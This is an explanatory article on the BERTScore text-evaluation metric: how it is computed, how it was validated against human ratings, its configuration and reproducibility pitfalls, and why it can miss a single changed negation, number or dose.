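# BERTScore and its limits when similar texts differ in a few critical terms

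## What was BERTScore built to do?

BERTScore is an automatic metric for machine-generated text. It scores how close the text is in meaning to a correct answer written by a person. A pretrained language model turns each word of both texts into a list of numbers, and the score is based on how near the words of one text lie to the words of the other. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues proposed the metric in *BERTScore* (2019), a preprint from Cornell University and the software company ASAPP, and the machine learning conference ICLR published the paper in 2020. Researchers first applied the metric to translation and image captions, and many have since used it for summarisation and medical writing.

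Doubts about BERTScore centre on pairs of texts that share almost all their words but differ in a critical term, meaning a word, number or negation that, if changed, would alter the meaning or the reader's decision. For example, "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" differ only in the word "not". BERTScore's designers were trying to solve nearly the opposite problem, which helps explain why a metric of meaning might have trouble with such pairs.

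### Scoring against a reference

A team that builds a translation system needs to know whether a new version is better than the last. Bilingual readers can judge that, but this takes time and money. So the team keeps a test set of sentences with professional translations, called references. A program scores the system's translation of each sentence, called the candidate, against its reference. The average score over the test set serves as an estimate of the system's quality. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) notes that teams often use such a score to choose between two systems without any human evaluation.

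For a long time the usual score was BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It computes precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, typically for runs of one to four words, and combines the four results in a geometric average. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a matching word doesn't raise the score. BLEU also penalizes very short candidates. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin proposed in 2004, became the common choice for summaries. It also counts n-grams, usually single words and pairs, but emphasizes recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the candidate. One variant, ROUGE-L, instead finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

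This works tolerably when a good candidate happens to use the reference's words. But a sentence has many correct translations, and the reference is only one of them. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trouble with the reference "people like foreign cars". One candidate for it is a fair paraphrase and the other is about travel:

| Candidate | Single words found in the reference | Two-word runs found in the reference |
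|---|---|---|
| consumers prefer imported cars | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| people like visiting places abroad | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |

The travel sentence does better on both counts, so BLEU scores it higher. METEOR also scores it higher. This 2005 metric tries to improve on BLEU by also accepting word stems, synonyms and listed paraphrases. It depends on hand-built resources such as a synonym lexicon, and its full set of features is available for only five languages.

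A second problem is that word counts can miss changes in word order. If a candidate turns "A because B" into "B because A", where A and B are long phrases, nearly every short run of words stays the same, so BLEU with a two-word window lowers the score very little. Word counts are too lenient here, whereas they were too harsh in the cars example. The 2019 paper proposed BERTScore to address both problems, though the method fits the paraphrase problem most naturally.

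### Tokens, vectors and the angle between them

Language models process text as tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a tokenizer splits an unfamiliar word into several familiar fragments. BERTScore is named after BERT, an encoder, which is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a vector (a list of numbers, 768 in the standard size) for each one. BERT's developers trained it on large amounts of raw text by hiding some of the words and adjusting the network until it could predict them from the surrounding words. This required no hand-labeled data, which is partly why BERT models were already available for 104 languages when the BERTScore paper appeared.

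These vectors are embeddings. Older methods stored one fixed embedding per word, so "cold" had the same vector in "a cold morning" as in "she caught a cold". BERT produces contextual embeddings, which depend on the other words in the sentence, and it gives the two uses of "cold" different vectors. Words used in similar surroundings tend to have similar vectors, so "imported" can lie close to "foreign" despite their different spellings.

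Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom divides out the vectors' lengths so that only their directions count. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For each token, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the other text, then averages these similarities. BLEU counts each run of words as a match or a miss, while BERTScore gives partial credit for near matches, so "consumers prefer imported cars" can get substantial credit.

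BERTScore's designers wanted a simple metric that would work across tasks. Several rival metrics of the time, including RUSE, were trained on human ratings to predict how a person would grade a sentence. Those ratings are expensive to collect, and a metric trained on ratings of one kind of text may do poorly on another. BERTScore uses the encoder unmodified, with no training on ratings. It also runs quickly. On a single consumer graphics card, Zhang and colleagues scored a test set of 2,998 sentences in 15.6 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for a standard BLEU program.

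### How the designers tested it

A metric that stands in for human judgment has to rank texts roughly as people do. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people grade the output of many translation systems on the same texts, and a companion contest compares automatic metrics by how closely they match those grades. For their main test, Zhang and colleagues used the 2018 data, which covered 149 systems and 14 language pairs, all to or from English. The texts came from WMT's news translation task, and annotators rated each translation on a continuous scale, a method called direct assessment.

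The sentence-level comparison matters most here. *Results of the WMT18 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, 2018) describes it as how often a metric agrees with people about a sentence's quality relative to alternative outputs. Kendall's tau measures this agreement by taking the number of comparisons that the metric and people order the same way, subtracting the number they order differently, and dividing the result by the total. A tau of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The results for translation into English were as follows.

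| Source language | BLEU | BERTScore (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | .233 | .404 |
| German | .415 | .550 |
| Estonian | .285 | .397 |
| Finnish | .154 | .296 |
| Russian | .228 | .353 |
| Turkish | .145 | .292 |
| Chinese | .178 | .264 |

F1 combines precision and recall, and the paper recommends it for general use. BERTScore beats BLEU in every row, and also for translation out of English. Leaving ties aside, a tau of .550 for German means that BERTScore ranks the two sentences as people do in about 78 of every 100 comparisons, while BLEU does so in about 71. For Chinese the figures are roughly 63 and 59. The improvement was consistent, but even for German, the best row in the table, BERTScore still picked the wrong sentence more than one time in five.

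For whole systems, where the errors on single sentences average out, both metrics correlated much better with human scores and the gap between them shrank. Across the 16 systems that translated German into English, BERTScore's correlation was .999 and BLEU's was .971. For Turkish to English, BLEU did better, with .657 to BERTScore's .499, but there were only five systems. When the researchers created 10,000 artificial systems by mixing sentences from the real ones, BERTScore did better, with .760 to BLEU's .586. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) later showed that correlations of this kind depend heavily on which translations are included, especially outliers, and often lead to false confidence in a metric.

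BERTScore's results on image captions were more mixed. Across twelve captioning systems, its recall had a correlation of .888 with the share of captions that people rated as good as a human's or better, but the recommended F1 reached only .322. BLEU had almost no correlation (−.019). The paper also tested BERTScore on adversarial paraphrases, which are sentence pairs with swapped words. This test is directly relevant to comparing texts that share vocabulary.

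### What a correlation leaves out

A tau of .550 is an average over a large pool of comparisons, about 78,000 for German. It measures how often the metric disagrees with people, but not why. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) starts from the observation that correlations with human judgment reveal little about when and why a metric goes wrong.

A little arithmetic shows how much can hide in the average. Suppose that one comparison in fifty turns on a lost negation, and that the metric gets every one of those wrong. Compared with a metric that gets them all right, its agreement with people drops by two percentage points, say from 77.5 to 75.5 percent, and tau goes from .55 to .51. That is still far ahead of BLEU's .415. A metric could be completely blind to negation, in other words, and still come out of this kind of validation looking like a clear advance. The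 same goes for wrong dates or doses, which may be rarer still in news translation. (The figure of one in fifty is made up for the example. The true rate would depend on the systems and the texts.)

Sentence-level agreement measures whether a metric and human judges prefer the same candidate when comparing translations of one source sentence. The WMT18 data did not test whether a reader can use a single score to decide if a particular text is safe to use.

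### Where it has stood since

The first large independent check of BERTScore ranked it sixth among twelve metrics. Kocmi and colleagues gathered 2.3 million human judgments of sentences from 4,380 translation systems, then measured how often each metric and the human judges preferred the same system in a pair. Over 3,344 pairs, BERTScore agreed with people 78.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent for BLEU and 83.4 percent for COMET, the best metric. COMET, unlike BERTScore, learns from human ratings, and the researchers recommended it as the main metric. Much of the remaining disagreement came from pairs that people could barely tell apart. On pairs where the human preference was statistically significant, BERTScore agreed with people 92.2 percent of the time and COMET 96.5 percent. The gap was much larger on a small set of parliamentary discussions, at 71.8 against 93.6 percent.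 Hanna and Bojar summarize the study's verdict on BERTScore as "middle-of-the-road, though better than BLEU", which seems fair.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, describe BERTScore as superseded among translation metrics, though they kept it in their benchmark because it is still widely used. But it outscored some newer metrics on single segments in the 2025 WMT contest. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, place it in the third-ranked group on that task, with an agreement rate of .553. The rate was .543 for BLEU, .539 for COMET's 2022 version, and .489 for GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade the text. For ranking whole systems, GPT-4.1 scored .849, while BERTScore scored .770 and was in the sixth group.

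The organisers called the segment-level result surprising and could not fully explain it. They noted that the source texts were deliberately hard, longer than usual and fewer in number, and that the languages were more varied. Gaps of a hundredth mean little when every metric is this far from full agreement. Still, the result gave people a new reason to choose BERTScore, and some have chosen it for texts very different from news.

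### Specialised texts

*Syntax as a Rosetta Stone* (2026), a study of machine translation for Coptic, uses BERTScore F1 as its primary metric and cites the WMT25 correlations as the reason, but none of the sixteen language pairs in that contest involved Coptic. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports BERTScore for emergency messages, using the software package's default settings, alongside BLEU, COMET and a metric that counts shared characters. In a public health notice, a wrong number or a missing "not" could matter more than all the other words combined.

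In the United States, most trials of regulated drugs and devices need an entry on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and staff write these entries by hand from the trial's protocol. Baluguri and Anderson (2026), in *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*, built ChatCT, a GPT-4 system that drafts the entries. On 29 protocols from the University of California, Davis, the drafts had a mean BERTScore F1 of 0.82 against the human entries, so the researchers describe the two as highly similar. The median for each of the four parts of an entry, from study design to outcome measures, was 0.81 or 0.82.

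Baluguri and Anderson also matched the medical concepts in each draft against the protocol and ran a checklist of the registry's formatting rules. The checklist measures whether a field is present and in the right form, not whether its content is accurate. A draft with "Phase 2" in a properly labelled phase field would pass even if the trial was in Phase 3. Whether BERTScore would reveal the mistake depends on how much one wrong digit can lower an average over all the tokens in the entry.

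## How is the score computed?

BERTScore averages the best-match similarity of every token, so one wrong digit in a long registry entry contributes only one of hundreds of values. The digit also changes the vectors of the tokens around it, so its full effect depends on the details of the calculation.

### From two texts to a grid of similarities

First, the program splits both texts into tokens with the encoder's tokenizer. A rare drug name may become four or five fragments, each of which counts as much as an ordinary word. The tokenizer also adds a marker at the start and end of each text.

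The encoder processes the reference and the candidate separately, so the reference does not affect the candidate's vectors. The encoder has 12 layers in the standard BERT and 24 in the larger models, and each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the same text. Adding "no" to a sentence therefore changes the vectors of its other words a little.

BERTScore uses the vectors from one of the model's layers, which the user or the software chooses in advance. It divides each vector by its length, so the cosine similarity of two vectors equals their dot product. A single matrix multiplication then gives the similarity of every reference token to every candidate token. *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, from a newer implementation of the metric called modern-bert-score, does this in one line and finds the best matches in two more.

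Suppose the reference is "scan shows fracture" and the candidate is "scan shows no fracture", with one token per word. The grid might look like this, with made-up numbers instead of a real encoder's output.

| Reference ↓ / Candidate → | scan | shows | no | fracture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scan | **.97** | .74 | .70 | .80 |
| shows | .75 | **.97** | **.78** | .73 |
| fracture | .81 | .72 | .76 | **.96** |

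The bold entries are the best matches. The shared words score slightly below 1 because "no" changes their context. "No" has no counterpart in the reference, and its best match is "shows".

### Precision, recall and F1

Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ be the normalised vectors of the *k* reference tokens, and *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ those of the *m* candidate tokens. Zhang and colleagues define three scores:

Recall: R = (1/*k*) Σᵢ maxⱼ (*x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ)

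Precision: P = (1/*m*) Σⱼ maxᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The index *i* runs over the reference tokens and *j* over the candidate tokens. Recall takes the largest number in each row of the grid and averages over the rows, while precision does the same with the columns. In the example:

R = (.97 + .97 + .96) / 3 = .967

P = (.97 + .97 + .78 + .96) / 4 = .92

F1 = (2 × .92 × .967) / (.92 + .967) = .943

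An exact copy of the reference would score 1, so inserting "no" lowers the score by .057 here. The poor match of "no" itself accounts for .024 of that. If "no" had matched as well as the other words do on average, precision would equal recall and F1 would be .967. The remaining .033 comes from small shifts in the vectors of the shared words. With a real encoder the split could be quite different, but a critical term always affects the score in these two ways.

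"No" doesn't enter the recall sum, because recall measures only how well each reference token is matched in the candidate. Someone who reported only recall would get .967. If the two texts swapped roles, the candidate would be missing a "no" that is in the reference. Recall would then be .92 and precision .967, and F1 would stay the same.

Precision and recall capture different things. Zhang and colleagues tested both on a Microsoft dataset of shortened texts, which people had rated separately for how well they kept the original meaning and how grammatical they were. Recall had a correlation of .64 with the meaning ratings and .29 with the grammar ratings. Precision had a correlation of .36 with meaning and .47 with grammar, and F1 fell in between, at .58 for meaning and .41 for grammar. If a candidate has several references, the program scores it against each one and keeps the highest score.

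### Weighting rare tokens

The plain formulas give "the" as much weight as "fracture". An optional setting, idf weighting, changes this. The abbreviation stands for inverse document frequency, and the idea is that a word that occurs in few texts tells a reader more about a particular text than a word that occurs in most of them. For a token *w*,

idf(*w*) = −log (*n*_w / *M*)

where *M* is the number of references in the test set and *n*_w is the number of references that contain *w*. Recall then becomes a weighted average:

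R = Σᵢ idf(*x*ᵢ) maxⱼ (*x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ) / Σᵢ idf(*x*ᵢ)

Here idf(*x*ᵢ) is the weight of the token that *x*ᵢ represents. Precision works the same way with the candidate's tokens, and its weights also come from the references, so the weights are the same for every system compared on the same test set.

A candidate may contain tokens that occur in none of the references, and the formula would then take the logarithm of zero. To avoid this, the software adds one to both the number of references, *M*, and the number that contain the token, *n*_w, and computes the weight as log((*M* + 1) / (*n*_w + 1)). With 1,000 references, a token that occurs in 900 of them has a weight of about 0.11, and one that occurs in nine has a weight of about 4.6, roughly 44 times as much.

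The idf weights are not very informative when there are few references. With a single reference, every token in it has a weight of log(2/2), which is zero. Recall would be zero divided by zero, and precision would depend only on tokens that the reference lacks. *Source code for speechbrain.utils.bertscore* (de Langen, 2024), an independent implementation for a speech-processing toolkit, stops with an error in this case. Zhang and colleagues found that idf weighting did not consistently improve results on translations and left it off by default.

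### What greedy matching allows

The maximum in the formulas makes the matching greedy. Each token is matched to the most similar token in the other text, regardless of the other matches, so several tokens can share one partner, which BLEU doesn't allow. Suppose the reference is "no fever, no cough, no rash" and the candidate is "no fever, cough, no rash". All three instances of "no" in the reference match a "no" in the candidate, although the candidate has only two, and every candidate token has a match too. The missing negation lowers the score only to the extent that the encoder gives the second "no" in the reference a different vector from the other two.

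The formulas also don't use word position. "The nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse" contain the same words. If the encoder gave each word one fixed vector, as older embedding methods did, the two sentences would get a score of exactly 1, and so would any other reordering. Word order affects BERTScore only because a word's contextual embedding depends on its surroundings. The size of this effect depends on the encoder and the chosen layer.

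De Langen points out that the original package also lets a word's best match be a start or end marker. His own code prevents this by default, and modern-bert-score removes the markers before matching, so the same texts can get slightly different scores from different implementations.

### Greedy matching against optimal transport

One alternative is to give each token a limited budget. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, did this with a method from the mathematics of transport. Each token holds a share of its text's total weight, and the program looks for the cheapest way to move all the weight from one text to the other:

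minimise Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ and Σᵢ Fᵢⱼ = *g*ⱼ

Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the vectors of tokens *i* and *j*, and Fᵢⱼ is the weight moved between them. Under the constraints, token *i* of the first text must send exactly its weight *f*ᵢ, and token *j* of the second must receive exactly its weight *g*ⱼ. A token can split its weight among several partners, so the matching isn't one-to-one, but no token can be the full partner of many others.

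The fracture example shows what the budget does. Suppose that all tokens in a text have equal weight, 1/3 for each reference token and 1/4 for each candidate token. The three shared candidate words send all their weight to their counterparts. Each reference token then has 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 of capacity left, so "no" must spread its quarter over all three words instead of sending everything to "shows". If similarity replaces distance, to keep the scales comparable, the total is

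(.97 + .97 + .96) / 4 + (.70 + .78 + .76) / 12 = .912

This is lower than the F1 of .943, but the budget explains little of the gap, because greedy precision was already .92. F1 is higher mainly because it also includes recall, which "no" does not affect.

Unlike BERTScore, MoverScore also pools the vectors of several layers, uses an encoder with extra training on natural language inference (the task of deciding whether one text entails or contradicts another), drops punctuation, and keeps only the first fragment of a split word. Zhang and colleagues tested these additions separately, using the 12-layer BERT and human ratings of single sentences from the 2017 WMT data. The table gives correlations with the ratings for translation into English. "Plain" means neither method uses any of the additions.

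| Source language | Transport, plain | Greedy F1, plain | Transport, all additions | Greedy F1, all additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | .628 | .659 | .670 | .676 |
| German | .655 | .680 | .708 | .717 |
| Finnish | .795 | .817 | .821 | .824 |
| Latvian | .692 | .702 | .717 | .719 |
| Russian | .701 | .719 | .738 | .740 |
| Turkish | .715 | .727 | .762 | .757 |
| Chinese | .699 | .717 | .744 | .738 |

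Greedy matching did better than transport in every comparison without additions and in five of seven with all of them. A second version of transport, which moves pairs of words, was slightly ahead in a few comparisons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transport brings no consistent improvement. The extra training on inference had a larger effect, raising greedy F1 from .709 to .737 for Latvian and from .716 to .744 for Turkish.

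Zhao and colleagues, who designed MoverScore, found much the same. When both methods used the ninth layer of BERT, their correlations differed by at most .005 on four languages. They suspect that the matching rule matters little because each contextual embedding already carries information about the whole sentence. In *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) reran both metrics with the same encoder, and each averaged .718 on the 2017 data. The tie is more convincing because Eger also helped design MoverScore.

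This evidence all concerns translation errors in general. Transport might still do better on pairs that differ in one critical term, and correlations like these could easily fail to show it. The toy calculation suggests that any such gain would be small.

### Encoder and layer

The encoder affects the score more than the matching rule does. Zhang and colleagues compared twelve encoders and recommended RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT, for English. Their software package now supports about 130 encoders. By default, it uses RoBERTa-large for English, a Chinese BERT for Chinese, a Turkish BERT for Turkish, and a multilingual BERT for most other languages. A separate setting for scientific English uses SciBERT. A team that reports "default settings" for translations into several languages has probably used several encoders. In the package's documentation, Zhang and colleagues advise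 users to consider a DeBERTa model trained on natural language inference because its scores agree better with human ratings, but RoBERTa-large remains the default for English.

The score also depends on which encoder layer the embeddings come from. Zhang and colleagues computed F1 at every layer of each encoder and chose the layer that agreed best with human ratings in the 2016 WMT data. They chose layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large, layer 9 of 12 for the standard uncased BERT, layer 5 of 12 for XLNet-base, and layer 7 of 24 for XLNet-large. Correlation with human ratings dropped markedly in the final layers of all the encoders they tried.

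These layer numbers fit one dataset of translations into English best, and they may not suit other texts. Vu, Moosavi and Eger (2022), in *Layer or Representation Space*, found that first-layer vectors are more robust when the text is noisy or contains words unknown to the encoder. However, using the first layer probably makes BERTScore less sensitive to word order, because its vectors contain less information about context.

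In *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared the layers again, using French speech transcripts. People had chosen between two automatic transcripts of the same recording, and the researchers measured how often BERTScore gave the higher score to the transcript people chose. They did this for every layer of several French encoders and newer large language models. Middle layers often matched people's choices best, but for several models the final layer did, and the researchers say it's hard to predict which layer to use. They recommend tuning the layer for each application. Almost nobody who reports a BERTScore does that, and tuning needs human ratings, which BERTScore was meant to make unnecessary.

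### Long texts and altered texts

BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, two of which are the start and end markers, so the BERTScore package cuts off everything after the first 510. If a discharge summary has 900 tokens, the last 390 have no effect on the score, and a wrong dose among them does not lower it.

Newer encoders accept longer inputs, but using them means making more choices. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, scores long answers with the encoder ModernBERT-base. It cuts each text into overlapping windows of 8,192 tokens, keeps one vector per token, and matches each token against the whole of the other text. Each extra token in the other text is another possible match, so a token's best match score can only rise or stay the same as that text gets longer. The benchmark takes its vectors from layer 22, while modern-bert-score, a ready-made version of the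 same encoder, uses layer 12, going by its name, yet scores from either would be described as "BERTScore with ModernBERT-base".

People also change the texts before scoring them. *A Language-Guided Multimodal Foundation Model for Zero-Shot and Multi-Task Brain Signal Analysis* (2026) scores short answers to questions about brain recordings with the package's default English configuration, but first lowercases both texts and strips their punctuation, which the paper calls common practice. Lowercasing changes the tokens because RoBERTa is case-sensitive. Stripping punctuation can do more harm, because if the code deletes the characters, "2.5 mg" becomes "25 mg" and a candidate with a tenfold dosing error becomes identical to its reference.

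Some pipelines also remove stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of". BERTScore doesn't do this by default. Chen and colleagues tested stopword removal with three lists and found that it mostly reduced the metric's agreement with people. In English and Chinese, BERTScore was much more sensitive to the choice of list than MoverScore was. Many English stopword lists contain "no" and "not", so a pipeline that uses one may delete a negation before the encoder runs.

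Small differences in tokenization can change the score. RoBERTa's tokenizer creates extra tokens for double spaces, so the package's documentation advises users to remove double spaces from their texts. A faster version of the tokenizer gives different scores from the standard one. According to the package's changelog, an update to the library that loads the encoders once changed how the tokenizer treated the first word of a text. This lowered the metric's correlation with human ratings until Zhang and colleagues restored the old behaviour. Anyone reproducing the original paper's RoBERTa results has to install version 0.2.2 of the package.

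### Reporting the configuration

The package prints a short code with every score to record these settings. For the default English setup, the code begins with `roberta-large_L17_no-idf`, which gives the encoder, the layer and the absence of idf weighting. The rest gives the versions of the package and of the library that loads the encoder, and shows whether the score was rescaled so that unrelated sentences score about 0. Zhang and colleagues ask users to publish the code with their results. The code doesn't record lowercasing or other changes made to the text before scoring.

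Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results of four metrics based on BERT, and BERTScore's reproduced best. Across seven language pairs in the 2018 WMT data, its average agreement with human ratings was .354, compared with .353 in the original paper, and most of the individual differences were around .001. They attribute this partly to its configuration code, since two of the other teams published nothing similar. For MoverScore, they matched five of seven published values exactly. The other two were lower, and MoverScore's designers said privately that they had changed the preprocessing for those languages, which was documented in neither the paper nor the code.

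Unreported settings can also affect which metric appears better. The paper introducing BaryScore, a later rival that uses another form of transport, reported an average correlation of .692 for BaryScore on the 2016 data and .644 for MoverScore. When Chen and colleagues ran both, they got .694 and .685, which shrank BaryScore's lead from .048 to .009. The BaryScore paper didn't say how MoverScore was configured, so the cause is hard to establish.

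BERTScores from different configurations can't be compared. In an example from the package's documentation, the same candidates and references have a raw F1 of .959 and a rescaled F1 of .759. Changing the encoder can matter nearly as much. Zhang and colleagues scored an English-to-German translation system using multilingual BERT and a German-to-English system using RoBERTa-large. The raw F1 scores were .867 and .943, but they were .656 and .664 after rescaling, which accounts for how high each encoder scores unrelated sentences.

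## Why do scores crowd near the top of the scale?

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but raw BERTScore values from RoBERTa-large, the default encoder for English, often fall between .85 and .95. Three of the metric's designers report this narrower range in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a post in the BERTScore code repository. In the package's documentation, Zhang and colleagues call the range "exceedingly small" and acknowledge that good and bad texts get very similar scores.

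Scores crowd near the top for two reasons. The encoder gives even unrelated words similar vectors, so unrelated texts already score about .83. The score is also an average over all the tokens, so changing one token moves it very little. Rescaling removes the high baseline, but it doesn't give a single wrong word more weight in the average.

### What unrelated sentences score

To find the floor, Zhang and colleagues took sentences from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and paired them at random. The paper gives a million pairs and the post half a million. Two such sentences have almost no words or meaning in common, and BLEU gives them a score of about zero. The average BERTScore of these pairs is the baseline, *b*. The designers computed a separate baseline for each encoder, layer and language, and for precision, recall and F1. The rescaled score is then

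X̂ = (X − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

where X is the raw score. A candidate that scores no better than a random sentence gets 0, and an exact copy of the reference gets 1.

The sample output in the package's documentation is enough to recover the baseline for RoBERTa-large. The raw F1 is .959333 and the rescaled F1 is .759045. Solving the formula for *b* gives

*b* = (X − X̂) / (1 − X̂) = (.959333 − .759045) / (1 − .759045) = .831

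The precision and recall in the same output each imply a baseline of .8315, so scores for everything from an unrelated sentence to a perfect copy have to fit into the top .17 of the scale. In another example from the post, rescaling lowers the average score of German-to-English translations from .9311 to .5758, which implies a baseline of .838. The designers may have recomputed the baselines, but the difference only matters for scores very close to the floor.

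The baseline, the average score for random sentence pairs, varies by encoder. Zhang and colleagues' English-to-German scores with multilingual BERT, .867 raw and .656 rescaled, imply a baseline of about .61 for German. A raw score of .80 is therefore middling with that encoder but below the average for random pairs with RoBERTa-large.

Zhang and colleagues call *b* an empirical lower bound, but they compute it as an average. Many unrelated pairs must therefore score below it and have negative rescaled scores.

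### Why unrelated words get similar vectors

If an encoder spread its vectors evenly in all directions, the cosine similarity of two random words would average about 0. Such a space is called isotropic, and an uneven one anisotropic. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen words in each layer of BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo. Only ELMo's input layer, which doesn't use context, had an average near 0. In the other layers, the vectors lay in a narrow cone. GPT-2's average was about .6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last.

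A cosine similarity means little unless we know the average similarity between random words. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors in different sentences have an average similarity of .95. If random words averaged 0, this would mean that context barely changes the word's vector. If random words averaged .99, the word's vectors would be less similar to each other than the vectors of random words are on average.

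A floor like this can arise when token vectors share a large entry. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), which have nothing in common in their first two entries. Their dot product is 4 and each has a length of √5, so their cosine similarity is 4/5, or .80, whereas it would be 0 without the third entry.

Real encoders are much like this. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles and split each cosine similarity into the contributions of the vectors' dimensions, or entries. Dimension *i* of the vectors *a* and *b* contributes *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖). In all four language models they tested, between one and five of the 768 dimensions, which they call rogue dimensions, dominated the total. The table shows the most anisotropic layer of each model, along with two older methods that give each word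 a single fixed vector.

| Model | Layer | Average similarity of random tokens | Share from the top dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | .885 | 76% |
| BERT | 11 | .506 | 88% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | .745 | 66% |
| XLNet | 11 | .981 | more than 99% |
| Word2Vec | – | .130 | 3% |
| GloVe | – | .104 | 11% |

In XLNet's final layer, the top dimension has an average value of 180, while the others average −0.08. In RoBERTa, the problem also occurs in the middle layers, which BERTScore tends to use. The average was already .705 in layer 7 of 12.

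These figures are for the 12-layer RoBERTa, so they aren't directly comparable with the baseline of .831 for the 24-layer model. But BERTScore's baseline should be higher than the average similarity of random tokens. Greedy matching keeps only each token's best match, and the best of twenty random similarities is higher than a typical one. Two random English sentences also tend to share a full stop and a few words such as "the", which raises the score further.

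Rogue dimensions raise similarities overall and also strongly affect which tokens look most alike, which is what greedy matching depends on. A rogue dimension with the same value for every token would be fairly harmless, since it would raise all the similarities together. Timkey and van Schijndel checked whether this was the case by removing the top dimensions and measuring how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining ones could explain. After one dimension was removed, the rest explained 99.8 percent of the variation for Word2Vec, under 5 percent for layer 11 of BERT, and 57 percent for the last layer of RoBERTa. Removing three dimensions lowered the RoBERTa figure to 30 percent.

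The model doesn't seem to rely on these dimensions nearly as much as the cosine does. When Timkey and van Schijndel set dimensions to zero one at a time, the ones that dominated the cosine were generally not the ones that most affected the model's word predictions. The rogue dimensions mostly tracked a token's position in the text and whether it was punctuation. Subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation made the similarities agree better with human judgments of word similarity.

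### How general is the effect?

Researchers disagree about whether every model of this kind has the problem. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* is the title of *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024)

 and also its conclusion. The paper reports anisotropy in Transformers, the network design behind BERT and most current language models, whether they process text or other kinds of data, and even in untrained layers. It traces the effect to attention, the step in which each token decides how much weight to give the others. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found a counterexample in the larger models of the Pythia family, whose vectors are isotropic. Among the models that do show it, the size of the effect varies a lot. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found it far stronger in XLNet and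 GPT-2 than in BERT and ELECTRA.

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that the average similarity of random words mostly reflects where the mean of the vectors lies. Subtracting the mean from every vector brings the average similarity to about 0, no matter how unevenly the vectors are spread around that mean.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the spread instead, using the share of total variance in the single most variable dimension. Nine of nineteen encoders were crowded by this measure, with a share above 1 percent. On those nine, the best alternative to cosine similarity improved rank correlation with human labels by .055 on average, compared with .001 on the other ten. RoBERTa's gain of .057 puts it with the crowded encoders, while multilingual BERT was well spread. Removing the dominant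 directions from the crowded encoders restored most of what cosine had lost, though Parupudi notes that this also removes any other information those directions carry. The study used one vector per sentence, so it bears only indirectly on BERTScore's token matching.

Multilingual BERT's vectors are well spread, yet its BERTScore baseline for German is about .61, so both measures matter. Vectors can be spread evenly around a point far from the origin, which keeps their cosine similarities high, and greedy matching raises the baseline further. For someone reading a BERTScore, the baseline of the encoder in use matters more than the general question, and it is easy to measure.

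### Why rescaling cannot change a ranking

Take two candidates with raw scores X₁ and X₂ from the same encoder. Subtracting one rescaled score from the other gives

X̂₁ − X̂₂ = (X₁ − X₂) / (1 − *b*)

Since 1 − *b* is positive, rescaling doesn't change which candidate scores higher. With a baseline of .831, every gap becomes about 5.9 times as large, but so does any noise in the scores. Kendall's tau depends only on order, and Pearson's correlation doesn't change under a linear formula with a positive slope, so agreement with human ratings stays the same on both measures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and present rescaling only as a way to make the scores easier to read.

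Rescaling therefore can't fix cases where a wrong text outscores a right one. Fixing them would require changing the vectors before matching. *Improving Text Generation Evaluation with Batch Centering and Tempered Word Mover Distance* (2020) does this by centring the embeddings, which can change which tokens match best, and reports better correlations with human ratings.

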